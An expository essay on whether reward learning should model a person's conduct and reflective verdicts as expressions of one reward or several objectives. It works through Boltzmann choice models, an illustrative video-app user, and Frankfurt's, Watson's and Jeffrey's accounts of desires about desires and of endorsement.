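# Conduct and reflective endorsement: does a person have one objective to learn, or several?

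## Conduct, verdicts and the assumption of a single reward

Reward learning is the branch of AI research that infers what a person wants from what they do and say, so that a machine can act on the result. Most of its methods assume that a person's choices and stated judgments are all imperfect evidence of a single scale of better and worse. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long described people who seem not to fit this assumption, because they regularly do one thing while sincerely believing that another would be better. Such people may have one objective and follow it badly, or they may have more than one, and anyone who builds a system to serve them has to take a view on which is true.

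An imaginary user of a video app plays short videos on eight of ten evenings and reads a book on the other two. Each following morning, the app asks her which would have been the better way to spend the evening, and she answers "reading" on nine of the ten mornings. The app's log now holds twenty observations about the same two options, but her choices favour videos while her answers favour reading by a wider margin.

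Her conduct is what she does on those evenings. The term here covers clicks, purchases and time spent as well as deliberate choices. Her morning answers are verdicts, which are judgments a person states about what is good, right or better, for herself or in general. A thumbs-up she taps while a video is playing is momentary approval, a quick positive rating during or just after an interaction. Reflective endorsement is very different, because it is a verdict that a person keeps, with time and relevant information, about an action or one of her own motives. Her nine answers are not yet reflective endorsements, but they would be if she still stood by them a month later, after seeing, for example, how well she slept on each kind of evening.

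The definition requires time and information because reflection may help form a preference as well as uncover one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a proposal for using language models to help users think through their values, argues that in new situations people mostly form preferences through reflection and seldom have them beforehand. It cites consumer research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. If that is right, a thumbs-up and a considered verdict can differ by more than noise, because the person may not yet have a settled view when they give the thumbs-up.

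Reward is a function that gives each outcome or course of action a number for how good it is. Economists usually call it utility, and engineers often call it an objective. The everyday word "preference" is less helpful because it can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgment, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The user prefers videos in the sense that she is disposed to choose them, and reading in the sense that she judges it better. We can't tell from the log which she likes more.

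### Reading preferences off choices

The habit of inferring wants from choices comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists drop utility, which most of them thought nobody could measure, and work only from observable choices. Hendrik Houthakker later found the conditions under which a consumer's choices match those of someone maximizing a utility function, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates this mathematical program from two philosophical claims that are also called revealed preference. One is that choices are the only evidence about preferences that economists should consider. The other is that a preference simply is a pattern in choices. Hausman (2012), a philosopher of economics who criticizes the view, quotes two of its defenders,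 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, as saying that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms in the standard approach.

If a preference is just a pattern in choices, the user prefers videos and her morning answers are irrelevant. Beck sets out two standard objections to this view. First, choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. A man who swallows a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream has chosen wasabi without preferring it. Second, if a preference is just the choice, it cannot explain the choice, because "she chose the videos because she preferred them" would mean that she chose them because she chose them. A defender can answer that "preference" is a technical term in economics, and that economists can still use the word in its ordinary, mental sense outside their work. That answer may protect economics, but it doesn't help a designer who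 wants to know what would serve the user. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed Samuelson in defining preference by choice, and most now treat it as a mental ranking.

Data on saving and smoking give a further reason for caution. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They describe four American companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to opt in, 25 to 43 percent were in the plan six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 86 to 96 percent were. The change in paperwork is unlikely to have altered how much people wanted to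 save for old age. At one company, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. In figures from 2002, 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit.

Economists traditionally dismiss such statements as cheap talk. Beshears and colleagues reply that people sometimes act for show as well as speak for show, and that a good model of decision-making should explain both behavior and self-reports. Their figures show that many people act against their own verdicts, but not why. A smoker who wants to quit may have one objective and a habit that gets in its way, or may have two objectives and act on the stronger one each morning.

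### One formula for many signals

Engineers arrived at the same inference from a practical problem. Suppose a robot has to cross a room to reach a goal without dirtying the rug. A designer can write a reward by hand, adding points for arriving and subtracting points for touching the rug, but the weights are hard to get right, and weights that work in one room may fail in the next. Alternatively, a person can show or tell the robot something, and an algorithm can search for the reward under which the person's behavior makes sense. The robot then plans with that reward. This is called reward learning, or inverse reinforcement learning when behavior is the only evidence.

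Each kind of evidence at first had its own method. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, brought many of them under one model. It treats every signal as a choice from a set of options $C$, which may be explicit or may be something the designer has to guess. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a course of action, because reward attaches to courses of action and not to sentences or button presses. The probability that a person picks option $c$ then grows exponentially with the reward of what $c$ stands for:

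$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

This is the Boltzmann choice model, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, she picks it 73 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95 percent of the time at $\beta = 3$, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, her chance of picking the worse option approaches zero. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by starting from a person who settles for good enough and on average falls short of the best available reward by $\epsilon$. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all the patterns of choice with that average, which means it builds in no further assumption. A larger shortfall $\epsilon$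 corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

The main task is to specify $C$ and $\psi$. For comparisons and demonstrations, $\psi$ leaves the courses of action unchanged. In a comparison, $C$ contains the two options shown, and in a demonstration it contains every course of action the person could have demonstrated. Words are harder to model. "Avoid the rug" stands for all the routes that stay off the rug, each equally likely, and $C$ is the set of sentences the person might have used. A robot that stands still complies with "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The formula captures this because the alternative sentence is in the denominator. Switching a robot off is a choice between pressing the switch and leaving the robot alone. Pressing it stands for the robot's path up to that moment followed by staying put, and leaving it alone stands for the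 path the robot was going to take, so a press is evidence that the rest of that path was bad. A thumbs-up can also be modelled as a choice between reward and punishment.

Bayes' rule combines whatever signals have come in. The designer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before any evidence, and multiplies it by the probability of each signal under that reward:

$$P(r \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, \beta_i)$$

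The product is valid if the signals are independent given the reward. Each signal can have its own choice set, grounding and $\beta_i$, but the reward $r$ has no index because all the signals share it. This is the usual form of the single-reward assumption. More broadly, the assumption is that conduct and verdicts both depend on one reward and differ only in noise or bias.

Researchers still build on this model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings, in the model's terms, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to select which examples a human teacher should give. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) replace the Boltzmann formula with other likelihoods for ratings and stop signals but keep one "shared latent reward function" behind all of them. *Toward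 a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that AI researchers have largely adopted the inference from behavior to values without considering alternatives.

### The evening example with a single reward

In the user's case, an evening is a choice between videos and reading. A morning answer is a choice between two sentences, and the obvious grounding maps "reading would have been better" to an evening of reading. Both kinds of signal are then choices between the same two options under the same $r$, so only the difference $d = r(\text{videos}) - r(\text{reading})$ matters. In the model, the log-odds that a signal favors videos are $\beta d$.

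With $\beta$ set to 1 throughout, the evenings alone give $d = \ln(8/2) \approx 1.39$, a clear preference for videos. The answers alone give $\ln(1/9) \approx -2.20$, a stronger preference for reading. In the pooled data, nine signals favor videos and eleven favor reading, and the value of $d$ that makes those data most probable is $\ln(9/11)$, about $-0.20$. Someone with that $d$ would watch videos on 45 percent of evenings and call them the better choice in 45 percent of her answers, but the actual figures in the log are 80 percent and 10 percent. The pooled estimate describes someone nearly indifferent between the two, whereas this user strongly favors videos at night and strongly favors reading in her morning answers.

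Even the sign of the estimate depends on how many evenings the app happened to log. If it had logged twenty evenings at the same rate and the same ten answers, the count would be seventeen to thirteen and the estimate would be $+0.27$. With a year of evenings, the estimate would be $+1.27$, close to the estimate from the evenings alone. An app can easily record conduct every night but can ask questions only as often as users will tolerate them, so in practice the pooled estimate tends to approach the estimate from conduct alone.

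Giving conduct and verdicts different values of $\beta$, as the model allows, does not reconcile them if both values are positive. Multiplying $d$ by a positive number changes the strength of a preference but not its direction, so the same $d$ cannot favor videos in the evening and reading in the morning. If neither value can be negative, the best fit sets $\beta$ to zero for the evenings, which matches the answers exactly and treats the evening choices as coin tosses. A fair coin comes up heads at least eight times in ten about 5 percent of the time, so ten evenings are barely consistent with this explanation, and a year at the same rate would not be. A negative $\beta$ of about $-0.63$ for the evenings would reproduce both figures. Jeon and colleagues include negative values in their derivation under the label "anti-rational", but such a person picks an option more often the worse it is,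 which is a systematic pattern rather than noise.

Research on $\beta$ points to the same limit. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that earlier work often left $\beta$ at 1 or used one value for every type of feedback. They simulated people navigating small grid worlds and estimated $\beta$ from a few tasks in which the reward was known. The fitted value generally led to better inferences, mostly because it avoided overestimating people's rationality. In a test with seven real users, fitting $\beta$ also helped where the controls were slippery and demonstrations were hard to give. When the simulated people had systematic biases, though, the fitted $\beta$ often did much worse than a model that contained the true bias. For simulated people who were too optimistic about good outcomes, fitting $\beta$ brought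 no improvement, and at some strengths of that bias a Boltzmann model could not closely reproduce their behavior with any reward.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further and lets $\beta$ vary from one judgment to the next according to how reliable each is likely to be. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers.) This reweights the data. For the video user, a designer could use it to discount either the evenings or the answers, but would have to decide on other grounds which to discount.

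### Three structures

If noise cannot account for the user's record, the model has to change, and there are two quite different ways to change it. The table shows both beside the original. Each entry is the weight that an option $x$, videos or reading, receives. Dividing that weight by the sum of the weights for both options gives the option's probability.

| Structure | Conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
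| One reward plus noise | $\exp(\beta_c\, r(x))$ | $\exp(\beta_v\, r(x))$ |
| One reward plus systematic bias | $\exp(\beta_c\,[r(x) + b(x)])$ | $\exp(\beta_v\, r(x))$ |
| Two objectives plus a rule for which one governs action | $\exp(\beta_c\,[w\, r_1(x) + (1-w)\, r_2(x)])$ | $\exp(\beta_v\, r_2(x))$ |

The bias term $b$ consistently pushes conduct away from what the person wants, so averaging over more evenings would not remove it. With both coefficients at 1, the user's record fits exactly if reading is better by 2.20 and a bias worth 3.58 favors videos. Beshears and colleagues give an example of present bias, the tendency to put extra weight on whatever comes immediately. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and the person counts everything that is not immediate at half its value. In advance, the task is worth $-2 + 3 = 1$, so she plans to do it.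 On the day, it is worth $-4 + 3 = -1$, so she puts it off. They remark that she has "two competing sets of revealed preferences", and she has them even before anyone asks her what she wants.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built inference of this kind into an algorithm. They warned that treating systematic deviations as unstructured error risks getting the preferences wrong, so they modeled false beliefs and time-inconsistent discounting explicitly. The algorithm drew the same kinds of conclusions as human judges, who explained a stranger's odd choices by mistaken beliefs and strong temptations. Its weakness is that somebody has to know the biases beforehand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from data along with the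 reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this can work without some restriction on the kinds of error people make, because otherwise the system could mistake something else for a bias.

The bias could also be in the verdict instead of the conduct. If the user says "reading" because it sounds like the right thing to say, then how they spend their evenings reflects $r$, and $b$ distorts their verdict. A model with one reward and one bias needs an assumption about which of the two signals the bias distorts, and a disagreement between them is not enough to determine which.

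If the user has two objectives, her choices and her judgment can conflict without either being an error. She wants the videos according to $r_1$ and judges reading better according to $r_2$, and $w$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on $r_1$ when she acts. If $w = 1$, her record is consistent with $r_1$ favoring videos by 1.39 and $r_2$ favoring reading by 2.20. The rule that governs her actions could be more complicated than a fixed weight, and several possible rules come from models in which an automatic and a deliberate system jointly produce behavior.

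A person belongs in this last row, the structure with two objectives, only if they weigh their values differently when choosing than when judging, and the difference is more than a mistake. Someone who cares about rest, learning and company, and trades them off at the same rates whether acting or judging, has a single reward with several ingredients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which a person makes several distinct evaluations, weighs them against each other according to context, and only then decides. The model allows the weights to differ between evening and morning, but does not require them to.

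In the user's case, the last two rows of the table make identical predictions, since $r_1$ with $w = 1$ can stand in for $r + b$ everywhere. The rows differ in whether they treat the pull of the videos as a bias or an objective. An assistant that ignores the pull takes away nothing she wants if it is a bias, but overrides part of what she wants in favor of another part if it is an objective. Whether further data could tell the two apart is a separate, hard question that the formula does not resolve.

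### The case for a single reward

Parsimony is one good reason, beyond habit, for researchers to start with a single reward. A model with two objectives and an adjustable rule can fit almost any mismatch between what a person says and what she does, so easily that different settings explain the same behavior equally well. For example, $w = 1$ and a gap of 1.39 in $r_1$ explain the user's evenings as well as $w = 0.7$ and a gap of 2.9. Positing a new objective whenever someone acts against her own advice would treat every slip as a desire. A single reward with a stated noise level makes predictions that can turn out wrong, as they did in the evening example.

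Another reason to assume a single reward is that evidence about any one person is scarce, and a single reward lets all of it count. Baur and colleagues combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals in six simulated tasks, using a scale on which a system trained on the true reward scores 100. In one grid world the best single type of feedback reached 84 and all four together reached 100; in another the figures were 78 and 95. In a simulated moon landing, however, demonstrations alone did better than the full combination. The combined system kept at least 90 percent of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were corrupted, but lost half or more when the demonstrations were. Because Baur and colleagues generated all the feedback from one true reward, their experiments show that pooling helps when people have a single reward, but could not have shown whether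 people do. They leave real human feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, to future work.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of a language model received a person's choices, another received the written instructions, and both predicted 13 new choices by the same person. The copy given the choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the copy given the instructions 71 percent. Two observed choices were enough to predict as accurately as the written instructions did. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, the gap nearly closed, which suggests that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. We would expect this if a single reward produced both the choices and the instructions, and the instructions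 were noisier evidence of it. But the experiment judged the instructions by how well they predicted later choices, so a subject who sincerely thought her own gambles foolish, and wrote instructions to match, would have counted as someone who had written bad instructions.

A single reward also gives a designer a clear target. The assistant should do what scores highest on $r$, and where it is uncertain about $r$ it can ask or hold back. With two objectives, somebody has to decide which one the assistant serves or how to weigh them, and no amount of data on clicks and answers can settle that. Even Beshears and colleagues, despite their distrust of choices, look for one set of normative preferences, because policy needs a target. But a designer's or policymaker's need for a single target is not evidence that the person being served has only one objective.

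## Desires about desires: Frankfurt, Watson and what it is to endorse a motive

The video user's morning answers are about evenings. If the app gave her room for a comment, she might add that she wishes she felt less drawn to the videos, which is a desire about one of her own motives. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on such desires in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Gary Watson replied in 1975 with "Free Agency" and later included both essays in his anthology *Free Will* (1982). They disagree about what it takes for a person to endorse a motive, which bears on whether a wish like hers belongs to a second objective.

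Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, or to refrain from doing it, a first-order desire. People have many at once, and some are unconscious or conflict with others. A person's will is whichever first-order desire moves him to act, or would move him if he acted. It may differ from his intention, because a man with a settled plan to work can still give in to a stronger desire to do something else. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Someone has a second-order volition, a more specific kind of second-order desire, when he wants a certain first-order desire to be his will.

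Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a physician who treats addicts. The physician wants to crave the drug because he thinks he would help his patients better if he knew what the craving is like. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he may arrange things so that he couldn't take it if the craving came. He therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition, and taking the drug would not satisfy any desire he now has. A system that treated "I want to want the drug" as weak evidence of wanting the drug would misread him. The inference is safe for a second-order volition, because a man can want his desire to concentrate on his work to move him only if he already has that desire.

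### Three addicts with the same record

The three men in Frankfurt's main example have the same physiological addiction, and all give in whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to overcome it, and fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to restore the craving if it began to fade. The wanton has no second-order volitions. He may deliberate cleverly about how to get the drug, and may even have a conflicting desire to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire prevails. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and holds that second-order volitions are what make a creature a person.

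| Addict | His will | What he wants his will to be | Frankfurt's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | To take the drug | To refrain | He takes the drug against his will |
| Willing | To take the drug | To take the drug | He takes it freely, though his will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he wanted |
| Wanton | To take the drug | He has no preference | He lacks free will by default |

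An observer who sees only that each man takes the drug on all of a hundred occasions will infer that all three have the same overwhelming preference for it. Under the Boltzmann model, identical records have the same probability given any particular reward, so another hundred such occasions would not distinguish the men. The inference is about right for the willing addict. It is also right about the wanton's strongest desire, and he has no view about which of his desires should move him. For the unwilling addict, it omits both his desire to refrain and the fact that he sides with that desire.

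Seeing more of the men's conduct helps an observer tell them apart, but it doesn't settle which is which. A man who pours his supply down the sink is probably not the willing addict. But he could be the wanton, who may have acquired an aversion to the drug through conditioning and could do the same thing on a morning when the aversion is stronger than his craving. The willing addict would act to protect his craving only if it began to fade, so while it stays strong he behaves like a wanton with no aversion. Frankfurt distinguishes the men by how each regards the conflict between his desires, and a man who cares about that conflict can act just as one who doesn't.

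### Why stop at the second order?

If the observer could ask, the unwilling addict would say that he wants to refrain. It isn't obvious why that statement should count for more than his craving. He might have a third-order desire to stop being so hard on himself about the drug, and a fourth-order desire to resist that leniency. Frankfurt admits that the series has no theoretical limit and that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, with little thought about what is at stake.

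Frankfurt's 1971 answer is that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively. Someone who wants without reservation to act on his desire to concentrate on his work can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. His commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson finds this reply either lame or self-defeating. He argues that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders", and that a person could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, indifferent to which of them prevails. If a decisive commitment is merely a refusal to go any higher, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, then that explains the endorsement, and the orders of desire do not. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of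 a Person*, makes the same objection and compares Frankfurt's reply to Bertrand Russell's rule against sets that contain themselves, another ban whose main purpose was to block a paradox.

Frankfurt kept revising his answer to the regress. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters lists decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction among the ideas Frankfurt tried, and doubts that they succeed. One argument, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares the regress to repeatedly checking a sum. At some point the person settles decisively on an answer, and further checking has no point. The comparison helps Frankfurt only in part, because a sum has a right answer however long anyone checks it, whereas on his view nothing outside a person's will makes one desire the right one to act on.

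Satisfaction does better at stopping the regress. On the version that Sayre-McCord and Smith describe in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, a second-order desire makes a first-order desire the person's own so long as she has no aversion to it at some still higher level. The absence of an aversion is not another desire, so it needs no higher desire to endorse it. But this condition is easy to meet, since she may have no higher aversion because she has never thought about the matter, or because she gave up years ago.

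Frankfurt came to accept this. In his Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he describes identifying with a desire as accepting it, and allows that a person may accept it with approval or in "weary resignation". According to other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it follows that someone can identify with a desire without endorsing it. Thomas Scanlon, another moral philosopher, thinks Frankfurt's subject changed over the years, from which desires a person owns, as a condition of judging him morally, to wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. The video user may have accepted long ago that she is someone who watches videos in the evening. In Frankfurt's later sense she then identifies with the desire, even if she sincerely judges every morning that reading would have been better.

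### Wanting and valuing

Watson replaces levels of desire with separate sources of motivation, an idea he takes from Plato. On the view usually associated with David Hume, reason works out how to satisfy a person's desires but doesn't produce any. On Plato's view, judging something good is itself a source of motivation, and it can compete with hunger, anger or lust. Watson therefore distinguishes two systems. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, produces judgments of the form "the thing for me to do here, all things considered, is this". Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. The two systems overlap, but in human beings they seldom coincide completely.

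What a person wants can differ from what she values in two ways. She may want something she doesn't value at all, as when a squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value in the injury, not even a slight good outweighed by its drawbacks. More commonly, a person values what she wants, but wants it more than she values it. Watson illustrates the contrast with two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that a celibate life will be the most fulfilling for him, and he regards what he gives up as a real loss. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in frustrating them.

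This account avoids the regress because the first practical question is about actions. Watson says that people deciding what to do ask which course is most worth pursuing, and do not usually ask which of their desires they would like to be effective. Once a woman has judged that reading is the better way to spend the evening, the same considerations give her a reason to want her desire to read to be the one she acts on. Her second-order volition follows from that judgment and gets its authority from it. She can dissociate herself from one of her values on the basis of others, but she can't reject all of them at once, because she would have no standpoint from which to do so.

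Watson gives reasons to be cautious about equating the motivational system with conduct and the valuational system with verdicts. To value something is partly to want it, so if an alleged value never moved a person, we would doubt that she had it. The video user reads on two evenings in ten, which is some evidence that her answers express a value. But some statements that sound like values aren't. A man brought up to think divorce wicked may go on feeling guilty at the thought of it although he sees no justification for staying married. If he tells a survey that divorce is wrong, he may be reporting his upbringing. Desires can also affect a person's evaluations, so that she calls something worthwhile only while the desire lasts. A thumbs-up in the middle of a video could be an example. Because desires can have this effect, Watson identifies values with what a person would articulate "in a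 cool and non-self-deceptive moment".

According to the first set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Watson later conceded that a person may act freely on a desire for something she does not think best, because it is fun or thrilling or she simply loves it. So an all-things-considered judgment leaves out some of the motives people willingly endorse. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson also raises a problem about where endorsement comes from. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth, might have exactly the will they want. He says this problem applies equally to his own theory. Rechecking a verdict after a month, with more information, would reveal that it came from a passing mood, but would not reveal the effects of lifelong conditioning.

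Sayre-McCord and Smith accept that Frankfurt's account may capture which desires a person willingly owns, but they deny that people can always disown what they disapprove of. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to get drunk not to move her, yet that desire may still be so central to who she is that denying this would be disingenuous. They propose that, in another sense, a person's own beliefs and desires are the stable ones, which survive new experience, information and reflection, whatever she thinks of them. Their test allows for people whose better side shows in their conduct. It also differs from Watson's on the video user. If her pull toward videos has lasted ten years and would outlast most attempts to argue her out of it, it belongs to her as much as her respect for reading does.

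### Preferences among preferences

David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, proposed in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) that something is a value just when people in ideal conditions would tend to value it. He defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, this would reconcile Frankfurt's and Watson's views, since a person's values and her second-order desires would be the same thing. Frankfurt's physician is an obvious difficulty, because he desires to desire the drug but doesn't value it at all. Restricting the definition to things a person wants to desire for their own sake would solve this, because the physician wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients.

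The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey had already given such attitudes a notation in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). He treated "she prefers smoking to abstaining" as a proposition like any other, which she can wish true or false and can rank against other propositions. If $S$ is smoking and $\succ$ means "is preferred to", a reluctant smoker has both of these:

$$S \succ \neg S \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\neg S \succ S) \succ (S \succ \neg S)$$

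A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining and also wish she preferred abstaining. These preferences are consistent because the first ranks actions and the second ranks preferences. Writing them as two rankings doesn't imply that the second has more authority than the first.

Computer scientists took up the idea when they began to worry that recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, change users' tastes while learning them. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) sort a person's likes and dislikes by how the person feels about having them.

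| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Their example of a guilty pleasure is a film that someone enjoys while wishing he didn't, and their example of a guilty hatred is a dislike of exercise in someone who dislikes that about himself. A man who likes vegetables and is pleased that he does has a righteous pleasure, and one who can't stand gossip and is glad of it has a righteous hatred. Clicks can at best show whether a person likes or dislikes something. Two viewers may watch the same film to the end, one glad to enjoy it and the other wishing he didn't.

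Ashton and Franklin then distinguish disliking a preference from wanting to lose it, which the table does not show. A man may be a little ashamed of his love of soap operas and still be sorry to lose it. They call a preference about one's future preferences a conative preference. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he is missing out on many dishes. People also care about how their preferences change. The video user might be happy if discovering better novels made her bored with videos, but resent an app that did the same by secretly showing her worse videos.

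Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant across the road may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their preference for being healthy. They cite philosophical work for this claim but offer no measurements. Watson's point that some desires color judgment suggests some meta-preferences could be as short-lived as the cravings they concern. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender that respected meta-preferences would have a reason to change them.

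### Four things called endorsement

"She endorses her desire for videos" could mean that she wants the desire to move her, that she judges acting on it best, that she wants to keep it, or that she is glad afterwards to have acted on it. These usually go together, but they don't have to. Suppose the user comes home one evening having promised herself to finish a novel. She thinks reading would be the better way to spend the evening, but she is tired of supervising herself, and for tonight she wants her desire for videos to win. She would still like to lose the desire by next year. A month later she is glad that she watched, because she and her sister laughed about one of the videos after a long silence between them.

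| Sense of endorsement | Question that would elicit it | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order volition | Which desire do you want to act on tonight? | The desire for videos |
| Value judgment | Which is the better way to spend tonight, all things considered? | Reading |
| Wish to change or keep a desire | Do you want to have this desire a year from now? | No |
| Satisfaction in hindsight | Are you glad that you watched? | Yes |

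None of this makes her confused. Her volition and her value judgment differ in the way Watson conceded they could. Lewis's definition is hard to apply to her, because she wants her desire for videos to be effective tonight and wants to have lost it in a year, and both are desires about the same desire. If a designer asked her only whether she endorsed watching videos, her answer would depend on which of the four questions she thought the designer meant.

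The four answers should also be used differently. Her volition is about this evening and is weak evidence about next Friday. Her wish to change concerns how a year of recommendations should change her, and is compatible with one more evening of videos. Satisfaction in hindsight is the easiest of the four to collect and in some ways the least reliable. Hers depended on a piece of luck with her sister. A person whose tastes have changed also judges the change by the new tastes, so the willing addict would always report satisfaction. Her volition or her judgment could become a reflective endorsement, but by Saturday morning she may have dropped the volition and kept only the judgment.

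### A second objective, or another term in the same reward?

A defender of the single-reward assumption can accept everything Frankfurt says about orders of desire and still keep the assumption. On this view, people care about what sort of person they are, just as they care about money, rest, company and health, so a complete reward would also include a wish to be less drawn to videos.

An economic model shows how this could work. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, describes someone who cares about what he willingly gives up for what. The value of choosing $x$ from a menu $A$ is

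$$V(x, A) = v(x) - v(r(A))$$

where $v$ ranks options as the person thinks he ideally should, and $r(A)$ is the option on the menu that he uses as a standard of comparison. (This $r$ picks out an option and is not a reward.) Take an alcoholic who thinks he should prefer coffee to beer, and let $v$ be 1 for coffee and 0 for beer. If he measures himself against the best option available, choosing coffee over beer is worth 0 and choosing beer is worth $-1$, so he can feel guilt but no pride. If he measures himself against the worst option, coffee is worth 1 and beer 0. When coffee is the only drink in the house, drinking it is worth 0 by either standard, since he has given up nothing. Ji then combines this kind of preference with ordinary preferences about outcomes in one representation.

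So one function can contain both, but it needs more inputs. Under the rewards in the previous section, an evening with coffee would have the same value whether or not there was beer in the fridge. Ji's model includes the available options as an input, but it still doesn't cover everything in Frankfurt. By "preferring a preference" Ji means preferring to act as if one had it, and separates this from caring about the desire itself. The model can represent a wife who is upset that her husband chose not to wash the dishes, but not one who is upset because she knows he dislikes washing them, even though he does it willingly. To capture that, the reward would have to depend on what people feel as well as on what they choose and what they could have chosen.

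Jeffrey's decision theory suggests that the defender is right about many cases. In it, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose smoking tonight is worth 1 to a smoker and abstaining 0, and that her preference affects only which of the two she does. Then preferring to smoke is worth 1 and preferring to abstain is worth 0, so she must prefer the preference she has. She can be a reluctant smoker only if the preference comes with something more, such as thirty years of cigarettes or a picture of herself that she dislikes, and her reward can include a term for that.

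We can rebuild the evening example along these lines. Suppose that on an evening when the user feels the urge to watch videos, she gets 4 units from watching them and 3 from reading, but the urge itself reduces her total by 3 units whatever she does. Without the urge, she would get 2 units from videos and still get 3 from reading.

| | Videos | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Urge present | $4 - 3 = 1$ | $3 - 3 = 0$ |
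| Urge absent | 2 | 3 |

On an ordinary evening she has the urge and watches, because watching is then worth 1 and reading 0. She would also gladly be rid of the urge, because an evening of reading without it is worth 3. The same reward therefore explains both her conduct and her wish to be different, and it may even explain her morning answers. If she takes "which would have been better?" to be about an evening without the urge, then "reading" is the right answer by that reward. The previous section assumed that the sentence stands simply for an evening of reading. An app could check by asking, "Given how much you wanted to watch last night, should you still have read?", and someone with this reward would say no.

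If she says yes, the extra term does not explain her verdict, because she is ranking the same two options, with the same urge present, in the opposite order from her choice. A person with a single reward can have a desire about a desire, but a stable judgment against the action itself requires either a bias or a second objective.

The problem with the other answer, that second-order desires form an objective of their own, is that such an objective would rank desires. A ranking of desires doesn't by itself rank ways to spend an evening, as the physician's case shows. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences neither override first-order ones nor add weight to them, and that they bear on an action only so far as it changes or maintains a first-order preference. On that view, the user's wish to be less drawn to videos gives her a reason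 to join a book club, but no reason to read tonight unless reading would weaken the urge. This separation seems sensible for a single evening. It is harder to apply to a recommender system, because if each video slightly strengthens the taste for the next one, almost every recommendation also changes a preference.

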